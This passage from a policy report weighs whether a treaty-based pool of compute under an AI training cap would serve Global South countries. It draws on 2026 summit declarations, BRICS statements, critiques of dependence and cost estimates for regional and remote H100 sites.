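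The AI summit that India hosted in February 2026 also ended with a declaration. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counts 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed it, including the United States and China, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91. The endorsers recognised the importance of affordable access to AI resources for all countries and took note of a new network through which scientific institutions could pool their AI research capabilities. But nearly all the declaration's initiatives are explicitly voluntary, and none specifies an amount of money or computing time.

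Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN in July 2024 on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Also in July 2026, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which emphasises technology transfer and development. Most of its 29 signatories are low- or middle-income countries. Mills does not specify how much computing power members would receive.

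### Would these governments accept a slowdown?

On 12 September, BRICS leaders called for wider access to AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* contrasted the two appeals and reported that BRICS countries care more about using AI in factories, farms, hospitals and public services. The international AI summits have also moved towards these priorities, shifting their focus from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in 2023 to adoption and development in New Delhi, the first summit of the series in the Global South (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

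Neither the BRICS statement of 2025 nor the February declaration mentions a limit on compute, so they do not show that these governments would reject one, but they do suggest which limits would meet the most resistance. A per-run limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, would at least give Brazil the same right to develop AI as the United States, although American companies would keep the larger models they had already trained. An aggregate cap that fixed quotas at present holdings would be much harder to reconcile with a right to develop AI. Amodei's proposal has a similar weakness, because he wants any slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies.

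The BRICS leaders also warned in 2025 that AGI in the hands of a few actors could create "new forms of technological dependency". This is a reason to limit frontier training, but also to oppose exempting one international project in which most countries would have little influence.

Some people in the Global South want restraint as well as access. At the BRICS summit, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, backed Amodei's call for outside checks on AI companies and said that countries should neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* argues that everyone who cares about people in these countries should try to influence how highly capable AI develops, since it could cause a catastrophic loss of life. A dangerous system can harm these countries even if they do not own it.

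The governments' interests also differ. For China, access to critical components presumably means an end to American restrictions on chip sales, which a pool could not provide. India already subsidises GPUs for its own users. For Ethiopia, even a hundred H100s might be a large increase. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* recommends coalitions of countries that share a need, such as compute, skills or a reliable power grid, rather than geopolitical blocs. A treaty could follow this advice by letting each state choose a mix of computing time, training places and model use.

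Countries without chips also have other offers to consider. Xi Jinping told the BRICS summit that China would help set up an open-source AI community, support work on large language models and run training courses. In the Irish Times' account, he did not ask anyone to limit their AI training in return. If China stayed outside a cap, the pool would have to be worth more to them than Beijing's help. If China joined, it could make that help part of the deal.

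### How a pool would measure up

The table gives this report's own judgements of how well two versions of a facility meet the five demands. In both, rich members pay for most of a pool of 10,000 H100s, and every member gets a guaranteed minimum of computing time. The remote version keeps all the chips in one or two rich countries. The regional version spreads them over ten sites in Africa, Asia and Latin America, with 1,000 chips at each, and hires mostly local staff.

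| Demand | Remote pool | Regional sites and local staff |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Good, for users with a reliable connection | Good, and fewer users have to send data to another continent |
| Ownership | Poor: members own a share of machines that are out of reach | Fair: hosts have the machines, but still import them |
| Skills | Fair: researchers learn to train and adapt models | Good: engineers also learn to run a data centre |
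| Finance | Good, but nearly all the spending goes to rich countries | Good, and up to a third of the spending stays in the regions |
| A say in the rules | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty, though hosts have some leverage |

Access is the easiest demand to meet. Mills reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy, estimates that researchers and developers in all 54 African countries have fewer than 1,000 GPUs between them. If 150 states shared the pool equally, the African states could together use 3,600 H100s.

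Under a strict limit on training, splitting the pool among several sites would do its users little harm. A site with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days at the 8-bit rate. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same site would need more than 30 years to complete the largest permitted run, so a country that wanted to train at that limit would gain nothing from having such a site nearby.

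The finance ratings are based on the earlier estimate that buying an H100 and running it for four years costs $57,500. Hardware accounts for $37,000 of that, nearly all of which would go to foreign suppliers wherever the facility was located. A host could earn most of the remaining $20,500, though it would have to import some of the building's equipment.

Regional sites would employ fewer people than governments might hope. On the same estimate, staff and repairs for a pool of 10,000 H100s would cost $12.5 million a year. If half of that went to salaries averaging $50,000, the ten sites would employ 125 people in total. Courses for the people who use the chips would therefore build more skills than the jobs would.

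Hosting also has drawbacks. Data centres compete with farming for water in Brazil and are among the fastest-growing industrial users of water in India, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only about one megawatt, which is small for a data centre, but the choice of cooling system would still matter in a dry region. Inspectors would also have ten sites to watch, though a host that seized its 1,000 chips would need about four months to complete a training run ten times the strict limit.

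A vote in the facility would satisfy only part of the demand for a say in the rules. The most important rule would be the cap itself, and a country could have an equal vote on who uses the pool without any vote on how much anyone may train. MIRI's draft would leave the main decisions on the cap to the United States and China. *From Divide to Delivery*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that developing countries need influence over AI governance even if they have access to compute. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were not party to the major international initiatives on AI governance. Negotiators who wanted those countries to sign would probably have to give them seats on the body that sets the cap.

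### The case that a pool prolongs dependence

McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's plans would prolong dependence. He criticizes the first report of the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, which published its preliminary findings just before the Geneva meeting. The panel found that a few firms in a few countries hold the computing power, data and engineering talent behind advanced AI. It warned that a country relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. But the panel also wanted AI to spread quickly, with help from private investment and a Global AI Fund.

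McNeil thinks these aims conflict, because rapid adoption brings more users and investment to the companies that already dominate. A domestic firm can build a data centre that still relies on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The country then has more AI capacity, but its government may have no more control than before. He expects the fund to reinforce the dependence it is meant to overcome if technology companies contribute in kind, with computing time, models and training.

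He sees this as part of a longer pattern. In a study of the UN's work on AI since 2019, he found that the UN treated the spread of AI as inevitable and necessary, and concentrated on how more countries could take part. He thinks the panel makes the same mistake by treating exclusion from the AI economy as the problem, when countries also need a different distribution of control over it.

Okolo and Raji describe how dependence can reinforce itself. Systems trained mainly on Western data often work badly elsewhere. Skilled people move to the countries with the best jobs and equipment, which then gain even more influence over technical standards. The countries they leave have fewer people who could build an alternative.

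A pooled facility could deepen dependence in a way that McNeil does not discuss. A cloud company's customer can later try to switch to its own machines, but a member of the pool might have agreed not to, since an aggregate cap with tiny national quotas would make it unlawful to build a replacement. If the pool worked well, a science minister would also find it harder to argue for spending money on alternatives. Local engineers would become experts in chips and software that they could not make or change.

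This is a serious objection, but it should be weighed against what would happen otherwise. A country with no chips already depends on foreign suppliers, usually on terms it did not negotiate. McNeil offers no measure of dependence, so we can't tell from his article whether a fund would increase or reduce it. A fairly simple way to address his complaint about contributions in kind is to accept only money from companies and let the facility choose what to buy.

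His point about control is harder to answer. A pool would redistribute the use of chips, but the same companies would still own the chip designs, chip factories and frontier models. McNeil concedes that the UN has no power to redistribute those. A treaty among governments could in principle do more, but a facility with 0.06% of the world's compute would not.

### What pooling would change

The UN panel argues that advanced AI is increasingly beyond the reach of individual states, so "coalitions of countries or major stakeholders" will have to pool money, chips, energy and people. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) reports that speakers at a Duke University event in February similarly argued that countries could together reach a level of compute that none could reach alone, while keeping more autonomy than they would as customers of a large cloud company. The speakers also recognised that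 pooling might not reduce inequality if the largest contributors decided who got the computing time.

Most governments could afford a small cluster, since 64 H100s cost about $3.7 million to buy and run for four years on the earlier estimate. The claim that no poor state can build alone is therefore only partly true. A poor state cannot afford a frontier cluster or a chip factory, but neither could a modest pool. The practical case for pooling is that members can share scarce engineers, use each other's idle computing hours and avoid duplicating work. The Atlantic Council describes multilingual models, voice interfaces, safeguards and affordable compute as layers that many projects could share, and points out that without them each new project has to rebuild the same foundations.

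Pooling might also lower prices. Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official, told the 2025 Internet Governance Forum that countries have more negotiating power together than separately. But an order for 10,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 0.1% of the about 12 million added to the world's stock of compute each year, and Nvidia could easily do without it. A group of 100 states might get a better discount on the use of models, because it could offer a company many millions of new users. Its strongest bargaining position would be over the cap itself, because rich countries might badly need these states' permission for inspections.

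The World Bank's World Development Report 2026 recommends that governments buy models, cloud services and tools from several providers, so that they can switch between them, rather than pursue complete "AI sovereignty", according to Financial Express' *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank*. A pool that ran open-weight models would be one more provider. A country would be more independent than it is today if it used the pool alongside a small cluster of its own and a contract with an AI company, but less independent if it gave up the other two to join. Negotiators could therefore guarantee every member a small national allowance of chips as well as its share of the pool.

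### Is compute the main obstacle?

Many countries may have more urgent problems than a shortage of chips. In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, published by the think tank New America in July 2026, Kapur and Rosenberg used interviews, surveys and case studies to examine why people in the Global South use AI less than its abilities would allow. They conclude that adoption depends mainly on whether a system fits the institutions and working habits around it, and less on its benchmark scores. They also find that scarcity has produced inventive engineering, such as systems that run on small local devices, and that the gaps are widest for people whom society already excludes, particularly women.

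This kind of study is good at showing why a clinic stopped using a tool, but it cannot show how much adoption would increase if computing time were free. It may also miss projects that never began because nobody could get the chips. Still, it gives governments a good reason to doubt that hardware alone would increase adoption much.

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that many developing countries have little room for expensive AI industrial policies because their public debt is already high, and that governments often measure the full cost of such policies poorly. It argues that these countries can still adopt AI if they improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use the technology. This is a strong argument against a national data centre in every capital, but a weaker one against a pool that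 richer members pay for. Those members might still do more good by spending the money on something else.

The World Bank takes a similar view. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, says that developing countries don't need large models or big data centres to benefit from AI, and should adapt small, cheap tools to local conditions (Nairametrics' *World Bank tells developing economies to stop chasing big AI models* (2026)). The director of the bank's report lists power, connectivity, skills and institutions as the foundations to build now. The bank estimates that AI could noticeably raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, compared with 18.7% in rich ones.

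The internet access and computer skills people need to benefit from a shared facility are often missing. According to Okolo and Raji, only 27% of people in low-income countries have access to the internet. Vota (2026) reports in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* that mobile broadband covers 81% of people in sub-Saharan Africa but only 30% use the internet, partly because mobile data costs 20% of income per person. In 15 African countries, only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 have basic computer skills.

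African demand for chips may also be smaller than the shortage suggests. At a panel during the February summit, a speaker named Gitau put the continent's need at 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. About 285 GPUs running continuously would supply that, and the 3,600 H100s in the pool's African share would supply more than 12 times that amount. Gill's estimate allows for up to 1,000 GPUs in Africa already, so either the true number is far lower or many of them are old, idle or closed to the people who need them. Another panellist, Martin Tisné, warned of "white elephant" data centres that hardly anyone uses.

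Some useful work needs very little compute. The Atlantic Council reports that Crane AI Labs, a Ugandan start-up, used its own data to adapt a Google model with about a billion parameters. By the earlier rule of thumb, training such a model on a billion tokens would take less than two hours on one H100, but collecting that much good text in a Ugandan language would take much longer.

However, most of this evidence is about using AI today. Researchers who want to build models have different needs from a clinic or a farm, and successful services would need more chips as they gained users. Without a cap, a country could wait until it had electricity and engineers and then buy what it needed. Under an aggregate cap, the quotas might all be taken by then, so even a government that cannot use a share yet has good reason to claim one early.

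A treaty could allow for this by letting a state exchange its first few years of computing time for money to spend on internet connections and training people. The state would keep its claim to a share of the chips the facility bought later. Other members could use the hours in the meantime so that they didn't go to waste.

Some services also depend less on local infrastructure than others. Another article from the Center for Global Development argues that new infrastructure in Africa is slow to bring benefits, and that donors pay too little attention to text messages and ordinary phone lines, which people can use now. A farmer can ask an assistant for advice by phone without a smartphone or a nearby data centre. For such a service, a remote pool would work almost as well as a regional one.

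### A "Gavi for AI"

Countries could also pool their money without building anything. At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, Fabro Steibel, who runs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, proposed a "Gavi for AI" (Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025)). Gavi is an alliance of governments, foundations and others that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000. In Steibel's version, one group would raise the money and account for it, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide how to share it out. He said Brazil had only 0.2% of the world's computing power but needed access more than machines of its own.

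Without a cap, a purchasing fund is probably a better idea than a shared facility. It needs no site or host government. It can buy chips for one country, cloud time for another and model use for a third, and it can change supplier when prices change. It also separates donors from the people who divide the purchases, which would be worth copying in a pooled facility.

But Gavi is powerful because it is large. Steibel said it accounts for more than a third of the vaccines bought worldwide each year. Buying a third of the 12 million H100-equivalents the world adds each year would cost over $120 billion at 2025 prices, about 40 times the UN's target for its whole AI fund. The only sum in Digital Watch's account of the session is $10 million from British and Canadian public bodies for a computing network, enough to buy fewer than 200 H100s and run them for four years. OpenAI's Ivy Lau-Schindewolf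 told the session that unequal access was only part of the problem, because everyone needs more compute. OpenAI has an interest in building more, but she is right that a small buyer has little influence when everyone wants more compute.

Donated servers also require more from the recipient than vaccines do. A vaccine can protect a child for years, while a server needs electricity and engineers every day and has to be replaced after about four years. A fund that bought hardware would have to pay for all of this, or it would produce the white elephants Tisné warned about.

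An aggregate cap would remove much of the fund's advantage. When Gavi orders more vaccine, manufacturers can expand production, but if governments fixed the world's total compute, the fund could get more chips only by outbidding other buyers. It would therefore need a reserved share of the total, as a pooled facility would. It could then put chips at regional sites with power and engineers, and rent out the rest of its share to pay for model use and training in countries without such sites.
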